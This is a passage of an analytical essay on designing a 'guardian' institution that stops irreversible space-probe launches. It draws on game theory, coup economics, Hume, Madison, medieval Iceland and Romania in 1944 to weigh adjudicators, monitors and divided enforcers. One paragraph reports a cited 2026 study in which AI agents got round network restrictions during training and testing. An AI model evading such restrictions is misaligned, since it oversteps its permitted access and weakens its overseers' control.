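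Hurwicz distinguishes a legal game, which contains only the moves that the rules allow, from the true game, which also contains forbidden moves that players are able to make. He disagrees with economists who claim that a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing only their own strategy, enforces itself. The usual argument for that claim compares legal strategies only with other legal strategies, but a player with no better legal move may still have a better illegal one.

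The case for rival bodies is weaker where it assumes that officials act only within their legal powers. In the model by Persson, Roland and Tabellini, for instance, a president holds down taxes because the legislature will decide who gets the money, and he has no option of sending soldiers to collect it for himself. A guardian's charter likewise describes only the actions its rules allow, but the enforcer can also defy those rules, with a payoff of 100 if it succeeds.

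A second force set up to guard the enforcer would itself need a guard, and so on without end. Hurwicz notes that an infinity of guardians "is not usually available". Even a large finite number would not help if each level could overpower the one below. Suppose each level has a 0.1 chance of being corrupt, and an honest upper level always restrains a corrupt lower one. With one level, the chance of abuse is 0.1. With two levels or ten, it is still 0.1, because a corrupt top level can do whatever the enforcer could have done.

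Hurwicz did not think this made enforcement hopeless, since casual observation suggests that people largely follow many rules. One of his three reasons is that some enforcement is physical and needs no guard, such as the devices in car parks that slash the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit. An enforcer's weapons could also carry locks that open only with the adjudicator's code, though someone would then have to keep the enforcer's technicians away from the locks.

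Hurwicz gives more weight to people he calls "intervenors", who sympathise with the rules and have enough power, money or public respect to discourage misconduct by the guards below them. A retired commander whom the soldiers admire might be one. Intervenors end the regress because they need no guard themselves, and Hurwicz thinks they exist, though they may be rare. However, a long reflection needs intervenors for its whole duration, and an ambitious commander has a strong reason to keep them out of senior posts.

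Finally, Hurwicz argues that elections can help even where there are no intervenors. They could turn the endless chain into a circle if the people whom a law protects can also vote out the officials who enforce it. The guardian doesn't meet this condition well, because it mainly protects later generations, who have no vote today. A living electorate might prefer an enforcer that lets its own country's probes through. An election also removes a commander only if she leaves when she loses, so the problem of making her comply remains.

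### Paying, weakening or appeasing the enforcer

A ruler can make obedience more valuable to soldiers by paying them, without building a second army. In *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010) work out how much money this takes. In their model, a rich elite rules a country and wants to prevent democracy, which would tax it. It can build an army to repress the citizens, but the army may seize power. They call a powerful army a "double-edged sword" because a stronger army protects the elite better, but it also either needs more pay to stay loyal or is more likely to take over. The elite can do without an army and let democracy arrive, pay soldiers enough to keep them loyal, or pay them little and risk a coup.

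The wage that prevents a coup depends on γ, the chance that one would succeed, which corresponds to 1 − p in the enforcer's choice. It also depends on w, a soldier's income under military rule, on a, his income as a civilian in a democracy, and on β, the weight he gives to next year's income compared with this year's. The elite must pay at least

β[γw + (1 − γ)a].

With w at 100, a at 20 and β at 0.9, the required wage is about 32 if a coup has a 20% chance of success and about 76 if it has an 80% chance. The elite can afford either wage if it can credibly keep paying.

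Democracy has a harder time. A new democracy that inherits the army has no use for a force of repression and will disband it as soon as it can. The soldiers know this, so they do not believe any promise of future pay. One year's wage has to compensate them for giving up the chance of ruling permanently, and the minimum becomes

[β / (1 − β)] × γ × (w − a).

With the same figures, the wage the democracy must pay each soldier to prevent a coup is 720γ, where γ is the chance that a coup succeeds. If that chance is one in ten, the wage is 72, whereas the elite would have paid the same soldiers about 25. Taxes can provide at most 100 per soldier, which is what the soldiers would collect if they ruled. Once γ passes about 0.14, taxes can't fund the required wage and the army attempts a coup.

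The long reflection is supposed to end, so the guardian, like the democracy, has trouble making a believable promise of future pay. An enforcer that expects to be disbanded in five years will put little value on a pension that its former opponents must keep paying. It can raise its income by arguing that the reflection needs another century. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that democracy becomes safer when the country needs its army against foreign enemies, because that need makes the promise believable. The enforcer's equivalent of a foreign enemy is a group trying to launch probes. If the guardian deters such groups so well that they disappear, its promise to keep paying becomes less believable, which gives the enforcer a reason to let a few of them survive.

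Another extension of the model adds natural resources, which make coups against democracy more likely because soldiers who seize power also seize the income from them. A democratic government can tax its oil and give some of the money to soldiers. The guardian can't share the wealth of other star systems in this way, because nobody may exploit them during the reflection. It can reward loyalty only with the resources of one planet, while those who seize power may gain the resources of many others.

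If the guardian cannot afford the enforcer, it could build a weaker one. Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, study rulers who know that the army they build may later overthrow them. Amegashie (2014), in *Regime Spoiler or Regime Pawn*, summarises their result as saying that a ruler will pay the army a loyalty wage if he can commit to future pay, and will otherwise keep it small. Costa Rica went further and disbanded its army in 1949, which Acemoglu and colleagues think helped make its democracy so stable. The guardian can't do the same, because somebody has to be able to stop the probes. Any weakening of the enforcer also gives potential defectors a better chance of success.

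A weaker enforcer may not even be cheaper. In Amegashie's model, a ruler pays the army both to prevent a coup and to persuade it to fight for him if citizens revolt. Suppose fighting costs the army 6. If it raises the ruler's chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.8, the army will fight if his survival is worth at least 20 to it. If a weaker army can raise that chance only to 0.6, his survival must be worth at least 60 to it. Amegashie therefore finds that a ruler may pay a weaker army more when the threat of revolt is high.

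A guardian could meet one of these conditions and fail the other. Amegashie gives the example of Egypt in 2011, where he thinks the army was unlikely to remove President Hosni Mubarak on its own initiative but chose not to use force when millions of people rose against him. Similarly, an enforcer paid just enough to prevent usurpation might still commit dereliction by standing aside when a major state backed the launch.

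McMahon and Slantchev (2015) are more optimistic. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, they find that a ruler who knows how severe a threat is can always keep the army loyal by combining rewards with limits on its ability to fight, though this sometimes makes the army less effective. This result is useful if the monitor can tell the guardian exactly what it faces. But if the monitor underestimates the group with the probes, limits that looked harmless could let the launch succeed.

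A guardian can also share power with the enforcer. *Soldiers or Bureaucrats?* (Leon 2009) models a politician who assigns a general either to defence or to civilian policy. A general who prepares for war can win one, but he can also use that strength in a coup. A general who runs banks or builds roads does neither. When war is unlikely, the politician gives the general a role in policy, because an unprepared army does little harm if it rarely has to fight. Giving the enforcer a seat on the panel that defines irreversibility would be riskier, even though attempts to launch probes may also be rare, because a country can survive losing a war but a guardian that fails to stop one launch has failed permanently.

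### Control without a seizure

An enforcer with a voice in the definition already has some control over the adjudicator, and it can get much more without any formal concession. Collier and Hoeffler (2006) describe coup threats as extortion, in which an army threatens to take over and the government raises the military budget in response. The government stays in office, and no coup appears in the historical record. The guardian's enforcer could use the same threat to influence rulings, and it might never have to state it.

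Suppose the adjudicator values an obeyed order at 10 and a defied one at −30, because open defiance shows everyone how weak it is. Letting a project go ahead is worth 0. If the enforcer will obey with probability r, the adjudicator issues the order only when

10r − 30(1 − r) ≥ 0,

which means that r must be at least 0.75. It therefore withholds orders that the enforcer would probably have obeyed. A commander may find that the judges have conceded things she never asked for and would not have fought over.

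This can continue even when p is high enough to make defiance a mistake. With p at 0.5 and the original values, the commander would obey any order that reached her. But the judges cannot see her calculation, and they send no order if they think there is more than a one in four chance that she would refuse it. Defiance therefore has to be against the commander's interest, and the adjudicator has to know that it is.

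Such deference is hard to detect. In the equilibrium of Amegashie's model, the army never refuses a direct order, because the ruler does not issue orders that he knows it will refuse. Suppose there are a hundred dangerous projects, and the commander would refuse to stop twenty of them because they are from her home country. An adjudicator that knows this issues only eighty orders, and she carries out all of them. Anyone counting defied rulings would find none, although twenty dangerous projects went ahead. The commander has not committed dereliction either, because she ignored no order, and the record would show only that the adjudicator made twenty mistaken rulings.

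The monitor's analysts also notice that their reports on the commander's country never lead to an order, so they spend their limited telescope time elsewhere. The adjudicator then really does lack evidence against the twenty projects, so new judges can permit them in good faith. After a generation, perhaps nobody in either body will remember that the practice began out of fear of the enforcer.

Deference can also produce wrongful blocks. If the judges expect the commander to disable the launch site on day eighty-five whatever they decide, they may rush out an order authorizing it on day eighty-four to avoid a public defeat. The order makes her action lawful and avoids an open usurpation, but the guardian has given up the hearing that was supposed to prevent one.

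The charter could make deference harder by requiring the adjudicator to publish a reasoned ruling on every report, whether or not it expects the enforcer to act. To defer to the enforcer, a judge who thinks the probes are irreversible would then have to deny it in writing, where other experts could challenge her. She might still do so if she feared the enforcer more than the experts.

### One commander who needs nobody's help

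Hobbes and the economists treat the armed body as a single actor. Hobbes holds that an army's strength lies in its union under one command. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that soldiers have no conflicts with one another, so one commander can choose for them all, and Amegashie assumes that each group has already solved the problem of acting together. These assumptions make the models easier to solve, but they rule out a coup that half the army refuses to join.

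The argument also holds only if the enforcer can manage without anyone outside its ranks. If it cannot find the next launch site without the monitor's telescopes, or buy fuel after the treasury stops paying, it has less power than its weapons suggest. Acemoglu and colleagues take a coup's chance of success as given, so their model cannot show whether an adjudicator's ruling would change it. Hobbes himself describes the sovereign as acting with "the strength of them all, in him united". If that strength comes from other people, a commander who wants to keep occupying the launch site has to predict how many of them will still follow her after the adjudicator declares the occupation unlawful.

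## The case that force depends on obedience and information

In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, David Hume thought that every ruler has to make this kind of prediction. The many are physically stronger than the few who govern them, so rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion". He said this was true of military rulers too. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor could force his unarmed subjects to obey, but he had to lead his mamluks (slave soldiers) or praetorian guard by what they believed.

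Hume used "opinion" to mean beliefs such as that a government benefits people generally, or that it has a right to rule. Fear is secondary in his account because it also depends on beliefs. A tyrant can hurt only a few people by himself, and the rest fear him because they expect others to obey him. A soldier at the launch site may obey a commander he regards as a criminal only because he expects the soldier beside him to obey her.

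This gives the adjudicator limited help, because soldiers can have their own opinions about who should rule. Praetorians murdered the emperor Pertinax in 193 and auctioned his throne, and in 1250 mamluks overthrew the dynasty that had bought them and took Egypt for themselves. If the enforcer's soldiers all want their commander to seize the probes, then on Hume's principle their opinion strengthens her position. A reply to Hobbes must therefore show that the commander depends on people who would rather she obeyed the adjudicator, and that those people have some way to act together.

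Hume gives another reason to keep the enforcer off the panel that defines irreversibility. He thought that a rich class can easily stretch even a small share of power under the constitution, but has no pretext for claiming any if it starts with none. He was writing about property, but the same reasoning applies to weapons. With even one seat on the panel, the commander would have a lawful role and could try to expand it.

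### A ruler and two groups

The political scientist Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the policing of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 10 units. A ruler tries to take 4 from B, and each group either accepts this or challenges him at a cost of 1. He fails, and loses power, only if both groups challenge him.

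| | B acquiesces | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| A acquiesces | A has 10, B has 6 | A has 10, B has 5 |
| A challenges | A has 9, B has 6 | A has 9, B has 9 |

B wants to challenge if A joins in. But A is better off acquiescing whatever B does, since it keeps 10 instead of 9. B knows this, so it acquiesces too and ends up with 6. Weingast thinks such asymmetries are difficult for citizens to resolve without some central guidance.

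A has a reason to help B only if the ruler might target A next. Suppose that if A abandons B now, neither will ever help the other again, and the ruler will take 4 from one of them each year, choosing A half the time. A saves 1 today but loses an average of 2 a year from next year on. If A gives each year's income 0.9 of the weight of the previous year's, those losses add up to 18. When both groups reason this way, the ruler expects a joint challenge and leaves them alone. Weingast calls such a limit self-enforcing because the ruler respects it out of self-interest.

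The ruler can make A a counter-offer, though. If he gives A half of whatever he takes from B, A has 12 a year, more than the 10 it would get by standing with B. Whether A accepts depends on how far it trusts him to keep paying. Weingast applies his theory to the Glorious Revolution. In the 1680s, many English Tories stood by while Charles II and James II attacked their Whig rivals, and then James turned on the Tories too. The two parties combined against him in 1688, and the Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed royal acts that they regarded as unlawful.

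A public list like that one also solves a coordination problem. If group A would resist only over seizures of land, and group B only over unlawful taxes, a ruler who did both would face two separate challenges and survive each. With a public rule, each group knows which acts the other will treat as a reason to resist.

A commander who occupies the launch site needs suppliers to bring fuel and technicians to run the site. If only the suppliers stop work, she blacklists them and finds others, and if only the technicians stop, she replaces them too. But she may not be able to cope if both stop in the same week. When the adjudicator declares that her order has expired, both groups know which day to stop.

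### Soldiers who watch one another

The same reasoning applies inside the enforcer. Suppose that a soldier who refuses to help with the occupation gets 10 if it collapses, because he keeps his pension and his good name, and −30 if it succeeds. A soldier who obeys gets −10 if it collapses and 10 if it succeeds. If q is the chance that it collapses, he refuses when

10q − 30(1 − q) > −10q + 10(1 − q),

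which means that q must be more than two-thirds.

The occupation collapses if enough soldiers refuse, so q depends on what each soldier expects the others to do. If they all put q at 0.6, they all obey and the occupation succeeds, but if they all put it at 0.7, they all refuse and it collapses. In her calculation, the commander obeyed the adjudicator if defiance had at least a 0.4 chance of failing, and she took that chance as given. Here a small shift in what soldiers expect of one another moves that chance from zero to one, even if nobody's opinion of the probes changes.

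Dragu and Polborn (2021) make this argument about administrators whom a government asks to violate human rights. If the law defines which acts are legitimate, and everyone knows that everyone else knows this, it can coordinate what the administrators expect each other to do. Dragu and Polborn conclude that publicity and advocacy for human rights laws can affect whether a government complies. For the guardian, this means teaching all recruits together what a valid order looks like, because a soldier who reads the charter alone doesn't know who else has read it.

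A usurping commander will try to buy support, but her officers may doubt that she will pay. The central problem in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) is a leader's temptation to deny costly debts to past supporters. Suppose the commander promises each officer 100 for helping her seize the probes. Once she has the probes, nobody can make her pay. If the officers think there is a 30% chance that she will, the promise is worth 30 to them, less than the 40 that obedience was worth in the earlier example.

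Myerson argues that a leader can attract more support by organising supporters into a court that could bring him down if he cheated them. The guardian could apply this by having the adjudicator hear soldiers' claims about pay and pensions from the beginning. Soldiers would then have a personal stake in the adjudicator's survival, because an officer who helped to destroy it would lose the one body that could make anyone keep a promise to him.

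Usurpers can also use this theory. If a council of senior officers can depose the commander, her promises to them become believable, including a promise to share out other star systems. The council protects the officers from her, but it doesn't protect the engineers whose site they have occupied. The charter could make such a council harder to assemble by rotating officers every year or two, but soldiers who hardly know each other would also find it harder to trust one another enough to refuse an unlawful order.

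### Courts without an executive

In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) object to theories that equate law with a government able to enforce its rules. In a model they first published in 2012, the only official body classifies conduct as wrongful or not, and ordinary people do all the punishing.

Suppose a seller with two customers saves 5 by doing shoddy work and loses 3 for each customer who leaves. Only losing both will deter him. But the customers have different ideas of what counts as shoddy, so on any given occasion only one may be angry enough to leave. If both follow a public classification of what is shoddy, they leave together, so he does the work properly. Neither has to follow it, and each does so only if it comes close enough to her own standard to make a joint boycott worth what she gives up. If the classifying body regularly disregards one customer's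 standard, she will stop following its classification.

Medieval Iceland had something like this for about three centuries after 930. It had laws and courts but no king, army or police. A national assembly, the Althing, met every summer, and an official called the lawspeaker recited a third of the law from memory each year. Whoever won a case had to carry out the judgment himself. The harshest sentence was full outlawry, which meant nobody could lawfully feed or shelter the offender and anyone could kill him without penalty. A poor farmer with a claim against a strong neighbour could hand it over to a chieftain who had more men.

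The system broke down as fewer people came to hold the chieftaincies. There had once been several dozen of them, and a farmer could in principle leave one chieftain for another. By the early thirteenth century a few families controlled most of the country and were fighting each other with forces of hundreds of men or more. A court could still outlaw the head of such a family, but the farmers could do little to enforce the sentence. The king of Norway recruited several leading chieftains as his followers, and between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted his rule.

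An enforcer with decisive force puts the guardian in a position like Iceland's near the end of the Commonwealth. The guardian is slightly better off, because it can choose an enforcer that has to buy its fuel from outsiders, whereas a thirteenth-century chieftain could feed his men from his own farms. The choice matters a great deal, because an enforcer with its own refinery, food stores and payroll would have far less to fear from a boycott.

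Dispersed punishment is also slow. Outlaws in the Icelandic sagas sometimes survive for years because nobody nearby wants to attack them. A boycott therefore works much better against an unlawful occupation, which becomes harder to sustain with every missed delivery, than against a launch.

### What a ruling has to be like

These arguments depend on what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, a signal that lets many people expect one another to act in the same way. In his best-known example, strangers had to meet in New York without being able to agree on a place, and many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station.

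For the adjudicator's ruling to work like this, it has to be public. If three hundred soldiers each received a confidential letter, they would all know about the ruling, but each would wonder whether the others did. The ruling also has to be prompt, because soldiers who have spent three weeks helping with an occupation may fear punishment and be reluctant to admit that it was unlawful. Finally, it has to be clear. For example, "The order expired at noon today, and every soldier must leave the site by six" gives specific times that people can check.

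Publishing a reasoned ruling on every report, as proposed earlier to expose judges who defer to the enforcer, can make the order somewhat less clear. In a two-hundred-page judgment with four dissents, each reader can find a paragraph that suits him. The adjudicator can reduce this problem by announcing the order in one sentence, signed by all the judges including those who voted against it, and publishing the reasons and dissents separately.

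Calvert and Johnson (1998), in *Interpretation and Coordination in Constitutional Politics*, think coordination theories make all this sound too easy. Their example is two players who could cooperate in every round of a long game. One thinks they have agreed to cooperate in the odd-numbered rounds, and the other thinks they chose the even-numbered ones. Either arrangement would benefit both players. But each sees the other cheating in the rounds he thinks they agreed on and punishes him for it, so after a couple of rounds they stop cooperating altogether.

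Two garrisons could fail in the same way. Suppose the northern garrison believes that a commander breaks the charter when she overstays an order, while the southern garrison believes she breaks it only when she seizes the probes. When she overstays, the northern garrison refuses to help her and gets no support from the southern garrison. A month later she seizes the probes. The southern garrison now refuses to help her, but the northern soldiers remember being left on their own and do nothing to support it.

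People with different readings may still prefer a shared one. Suppose each garrison gets 2 if both adopt its own reading, 1 if both adopt the other's, and 0 if they differ. If they have to guess, then in the mixed-strategy equilibrium each chooses its own reading two-thirds of the time and gets two-thirds on average. Each would get more, at least 1, if both adopted the same reading. A ruling that picks either reading therefore benefits both garrisons, including the one that thinks the judges got it wrong.

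This stops being true when the stakes are high enough. If following the other side's reading is worth −1 to each garrison, each would rather differ, and it follows its own reading whatever the adjudicator announces. Irreversible actions produce this kind of disagreement. A soldier who is sure that the probes will ruin the future does not think coordination is worth letting them go. Experts may also disagree about the facts. If they divide evenly over whether the copying will stop after three generations, a ruling decided by a single vote will not persuade many people on the losing side.

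The guardian can avoid part of this problem if the charter requires soldiers to check only whether a current order covers what they are doing, rather than decide whether the probes are irreversible. Two soldiers who disagree completely about the probes can still agree that there is no order, or that it has expired. But this only helps when the enforcer acts without a current order. If the commander refuses to stop a launch, her soldiers would have to act against her because the adjudicator thinks the probes are dangerous, and their disagreement about the probes would matter again.

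Earlier cases can also help. Calvert and Johnson describe a constitution as a convention that people must keep extending to new situations, because the solution to one problem is never a perfect guide to the next. In their examples from Hungary after communism, the Constitutional Court derived more specific principles from a general declaration that the country was a state under the rule of law, and used them in later cases. An adjudicator could similarly begin with easy rulings that almost everyone accepts, so that soldiers and suppliers have seen each other comply several times before a hard case arrives.

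Hungarian politicians also held back from using all the power the rules gave them. The Socialists won a majority of seats in 1994 with about 33% of the vote. The parliamentary committee responsible for drafting a new constitution then required a two-thirds vote, later four-fifths, for any draft, which gave parties outside the government a say. Calvert and Johnson suggest that the winners feared looking illegitimate. This is some evidence that opinion restrains people who could lawfully do more, but those politicians expected to face the voters again and might end up in opposition. A commander who could seize the probes permanently would have less reason to worry about her reputation.

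### What the enforcer cannot see

Now suppose the enforcer doesn't know where to go. A group could be building probes at any of two hundred sites, and the enforcer has time to search only ten before day ninety. Without the monitor's report, it has a 5% chance of finding the right one. The monitor can let the probes leave by saying nothing, and it can send the enforcer against a harmless rival by inventing a report.

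The monitor has less power over an enforcer that has already gone wrong. A commander occupying a launch site does not need the monitor to tell her where it is. She can also build her own telescopes or seize the monitor's, although she would need analysts willing to interpret what they show. Publishing dated pictures of the site would still help, because the commander could not then credibly tell the suppliers that she had withdrawn.

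People can also see evidence of a problem without understanding it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at OpenAI got round network restrictions during training and testing between May and July 2026. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. A similar delay could use up most of the guardian's ninety days without anyone lying or taking a bribe.

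Checking the monitor is difficult because attempted launches are rare. A careful monitor and a lazy one will both report nothing for years. The economist David Rahman suggests a solution in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012). An employer wants a monitor to watch a worker, but the worker normally behaves well, so the monitor is tempted not to look. So the employer secretly tells the worker to shirk now and then, and pays the monitor for reporting it.

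Suppose careful watching costs the guardian's monitor 4 a month and catches nine violations in ten. If a real attempt occurs in one month in a thousand, watching is worthwhile only if the reward for catching one is over 4,400. Now suppose the adjudicator secretly pays engineers to stage fake launch preparations in one month in ten. A reward of 50 is then enough, because a careful monitor earns an average of 4.5 a month from it. The adjudicator could stage fewer fakes if it raised the reward in proportion.

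The monitor might respond by raising an alarm every month without looking, which would earn it 5 a month. The adjudicator knows which preparations are fake, so it can fine the monitor when an alarm leads to an empty site. With a fine of 6, a monitor that always raises an alarm loses an average of 0.4 a month, one that stays silent earns nothing, and a careful one that raises no false alarms earns 0.5.

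Planted violations work well against laziness but less well against national loyalty, since an analyst could catch every fake and still say nothing when her own country prepares a launch. Some fakes therefore have to look as if they come from her country. Making them may require help from its government, which might warn her. The engineers could also tip off the monitor in return for a share of the reward. The adjudicator has to keep the enforcer away from the fake sites without revealing which ones they are. If it fails to keep the enforcer away, soldiers may attack people the guardian hired.

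More than one monitor helps with the loyalty problem, because analysts from different countries are unlikely to favour the same launcher. It also requires a rule for how many monitors must agree. In the table, each monitor misses 10% of real threats and wrongly reports 5% of harmless projects, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule for sending a report | Chance of missing a real threat | Chance of a false alarm |
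|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 5% |
| Either of two monitors | 1% | 9.75% |
| Both of two monitors | 19% | 0.25% |
| Any two of three monitors | 2.8% | 0.7% |

Because a report only opens a hearing, the guardian can let either monitor start one and require stronger evidence before it blocks anything. When the monitors disagree, the adjudicator at least learns that one of them is wrong, which it could not learn from a single monitor.

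The monitors' independence is hard to achieve, though. If they all use the same kind of telescope, none of them will see probes built underground. Each monitor may also become less careful because it assumes the others are watching, so the adjudicator has to pay each one separately for the fakes it catches.

### Romania in August 1944

King Michael of Romania once redirected an army from a position almost as weak as the adjudicator's. Marshal Ion Antonescu had ruled Romania as dictator since 1940 and had joined Germany's war against the Soviet Union. The king, who was 22, had mainly ceremonial duties, but he formally headed the army and could appoint a prime minister. On 23 August 1944 he received Antonescu at the palace and asked him to arrange an immediate armistice. When Antonescu would not agree, the king dismissed him, and palace guards arrested him and locked him in a strongroom.

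That evening the king announced on the radio that Romania had a new government and would stop fighting the Allies. The announcement could serve as a focal point because soldiers heard it within hours, knew that other soldiers were hearing it, and learned from it what to do. The army obeyed, and within days it was fighting the Germans.

Several other things helped. A Soviet offensive had broken through the front three days earlier, so the king was ordering exhausted soldiers to leave a losing war. He had planned the change with opposition parties and with senior officers, who could pass his orders down the normal chain of command. Soldiers had sworn an oath to the king. German troops near Bucharest were too weak to retake the city, and German bombing of it gave Romanians another reason to fight the Germans. Antonescu was locked in a strongroom and could not issue orders. If he had stayed with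 his troops that day, they would have had to choose between his orders and the king's.

The guardian's adjudicator would have few of these advantages. Hume observed that people always come to see long-established power as rightful, and a king can draw on a respect for monarchy that a new court has not had time to earn. Michael also had a few armed men who would arrest a marshal on his order. A small courthouse guard might do the same for an adjudicator, but only if the commander came to the courthouse.

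Michael's later years as king show how much his power depended on having soldiers who obeyed him. In March 1945, with Soviet troops in the country, he gave in to Soviet pressure and appointed a communist-dominated government under Petru Groza. That August he asked Groza to resign. When Groza refused, Michael stopped signing the government's decrees, but it carried on for months without his signature. In December 1947 it forced him to abdicate. His office had not changed, but the decisive force in Romania was now the Soviet army, whose soldiers had never sworn to obey him.

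## The case for dividing the force itself

By 1947 Michael had no army that could resist the Soviet one. A guardian could try to avoid being in his position by never letting a single force become that strong. Madison proposed this kind of remedy in Federalist 51 for the legislature, which worried him most. He wrote that it "is not possible to give to each department an equal power of self defence" because the legislature necessarily predominates in a republic, so he wanted to divide it into branches with different modes of election and different principles of action. The Constitution had voters choose the House of Representatives every two years and state legislatures choose senators for six-year terms.

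In *Federalist No. 51* (Teaching American History), Madison also considered strengthening the weaker branches. He favoured a presidential veto but not an absolute one, because he feared that a president would lack the nerve to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in a crisis. Instead he suggested linking the president to the Senate, the weaker house of the stronger branch, so that senators would help him defend his powers.

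The enforcer is the most powerful part of the guardian, so on Madison's reasoning the charter should split the enforcer into several forces and tie one of the weaker forces to the adjudicator. For example, the smallest force could guard the courthouse and draw its wages from the adjudicator's payroll office.

Dividing an army doesn't work quite like dividing a legislature. Splitting Congress into two chambers gave each a veto, because neither can pass a law alone. Half an army can still fight without the other half, so splitting an enforcer in two produces two smaller enforcers, each able to act alone unless something physically prevents it.

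### Thirty thousand soldiers and half a million militiamen

In Federalist 46, Madison imagined the federal government building up a standing army to crush the states. He estimated that a country could keep at most one in a hundred of its people under arms, which for the United States meant 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers. The states could send nearly half a million militiamen against them, under officers chosen from among themselves. He doubted that regular troops could ever conquer a militia that outnumbered them so heavily.

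In 1914 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a rule for battles in which every soldier can fire at any enemy. A side's strength is the effectiveness of each soldier multiplied by the square of the number of soldiers. By this rule, 30,000 regulars would each have to be about 280 times as effective as a militiaman to match 500,000 militiamen fighting together. If the militiamen were split into thirteen equal state militias that arrived one after another, regulars about 21 times as effective could match all thirteen. Lanchester's rule fits muskets and eighteenth-century roads badly, but the comparison shows how much of the militia's strength depended on arriving together.

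Madison similarly thought that the peoples of Europe might be able to overthrow their rulers with weapons alone, but was sure they would succeed if they also had local governments of their own choosing to direct them. The state governments would do for the militias what the adjudicator's public ruling is supposed to do for the enforcer's soldiers and suppliers.

His numbers are less reassuring when applied to a guardian, because in his day a militiaman's musket was much like a soldier's. A million citizens with rifles could do little against an enforcer with warships and missiles. The modern counterpart of the militia therefore has to be other organised forces with comparable weapons.

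### Separate commands, shared keys and national forces

A body could divide its enforcer into five forces under separate commands, each with its own bases, recruits and payroll. Rulers who fear coups have long kept several armed forces apart like this, a practice called counterbalancing. Any three of the five together would be strong enough to stop the most likely defector. When the adjudicator rules against the probes, it sends all five forces a public order naming the three that are to act. If one of the three is still at the launch site after the order expires, the other four can remove it.

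A guardian could instead keep one force and share out the keys to its weapons. The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to split a code among five people so that any three can reconstruct it. The code for the enforcer's missiles could be the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, with each of five key-holders given one other point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so any three holders can work out the code. Two holders learn nothing about it, because parabolas through their points can cross the axis at any height.

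The kind of lock also matters. If the weapons don't work until three holders consent, holders who take bribes or can't be reached will cause dereliction. If the weapons work until three holders switch them off, the same holders will allow usurpation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) discusses both kinds of lock for AI chips. The United States and China could each hold a killswitch for the other's chips, or new chips could need continuing approval from several parties to keep working.

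A weekly licence for the enforcer's ships would allow fast action while limiting how long the enforcer could misuse them. With a current licence, the enforcer could stop the probes at short notice on day eighty-eight. If it then refused to leave the launch site, the licence's holders could decline to renew it, and the ships would stop working within a week. The commander could use that week to capture the holders or find technicians to defeat the lock, so the holders should live in different countries and the lock should be hard to reach without wrecking the ship.

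The guardian could also have no weapons of its own and rely on member states' armed forces to carry out its rulings. The United States once had a version of this arrangement. Under a law of 1792, the president could call out the state militias against a rebellion only after a federal judge had certified that it was too strong for the ordinary courts to suppress. In August 1794, Justice James Wilson certified that resistance to a whiskey tax in western Pennsylvania met this test, and President Washington called out nearly 13,000 militiamen from four states. The resistance collapsed before they arrived.

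This looks like a success for the judge, although Congress dropped the certificate from the law the following year. Six years after Madison wrote, the militias he had expected to resist the federal government were marching on its behalf, so forces under separate governments will not always take opposite sides.

### What five forces buy

Let each of the five separate forces have a 0.1 chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. Three corrupt forces can seize power together, and the probability that there are at least three is

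10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009.

Legitimate enforcement needs at least three honest forces, and the probability of having them is about 0.991. With a single force, the probability of abuse would be 0.1 and the probability of legitimate enforcement would be 0.9. Most of the safeguards discussed so far make abuse less likely but dereliction more likely, whereas dividing the force makes both less likely.

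The result depends on how many forces have to act together.

| Forces needed to act | Chance that corrupt forces can abuse their power | Chance that honest forces can enforce a ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 99.999% |
| Any two of five | 8.1% | 99.95% |
| Any three of five | 0.86% | 99.1% |
| Any four of five | 0.046% | 92% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

Dividing the force also makes the other two bodies more useful, and separating the functions achieves little without it. When a single enforcer could act alone, the split guardian had a 0.133 chance of abuse, leaving aside a faction that captures everybody. That was worse than the 0.1 for one body holding all three functions. With five forces, the chance falls to about 0.045, and most of what remains comes from a corrupt monitor obtaining an order that honest forces then carry out. The permanent advocate lowered the chance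 only from 0.133 to 0.117 when one enforcer could act alone, but lowers it from 0.045 to about 0.027 with five forces.

A commander who wants to seize the probes also has to recruit two of her four colleagues. If each has a 20% chance of joining her, at least two join about 18% of the time, so her attempt fails about 82% of the time. In the earlier calculation, she obeyed if defiance had at least a 40% chance of failing, or 91% if the prize was worth 1,000. Splitting the larger prize three ways leaves her with 333, which lowers the 91% threshold to about 77%, so she obeys in both cases.

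Her partners would also have trouble trusting one another. If three forces agree to take 333 probes each, the two left out can offer one of the three 500 to change sides and still get 250 each. The two it abandons can then make it a better offer. No division of the probes is safe from this, because any three forces can seize all of them. That makes conspiracies harder to form, but it also means a successful one might end in a war over the probes.

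### Common training, supply and allegiance

All these figures assume that the forces go wrong independently. Suppose instead that a shared cause corrupts all five at once with probability 0.05, and that each force's separate risk is lowered to keep its overall chance of corruption at 0.1. The probability of abuse then rises from 0.009 to 0.051. Even a shared cause with a probability of 0.01 nearly doubles it, to 0.016. If the whole risk is shared, the probability is 0.1, and the guardian's five forces protect no better than one. Inspecting the forces one at a time would not reveal the shared risk, because each force's overall risk is 0.1 in every case.

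Training is one possible shared cause. If all the officers attend the same academy, a popular teacher there could persuade a whole generation of them that the adjudicator is too soft on launchers. Political allegiance is another, since all five commanders could belong to the party that opposes all space travel.

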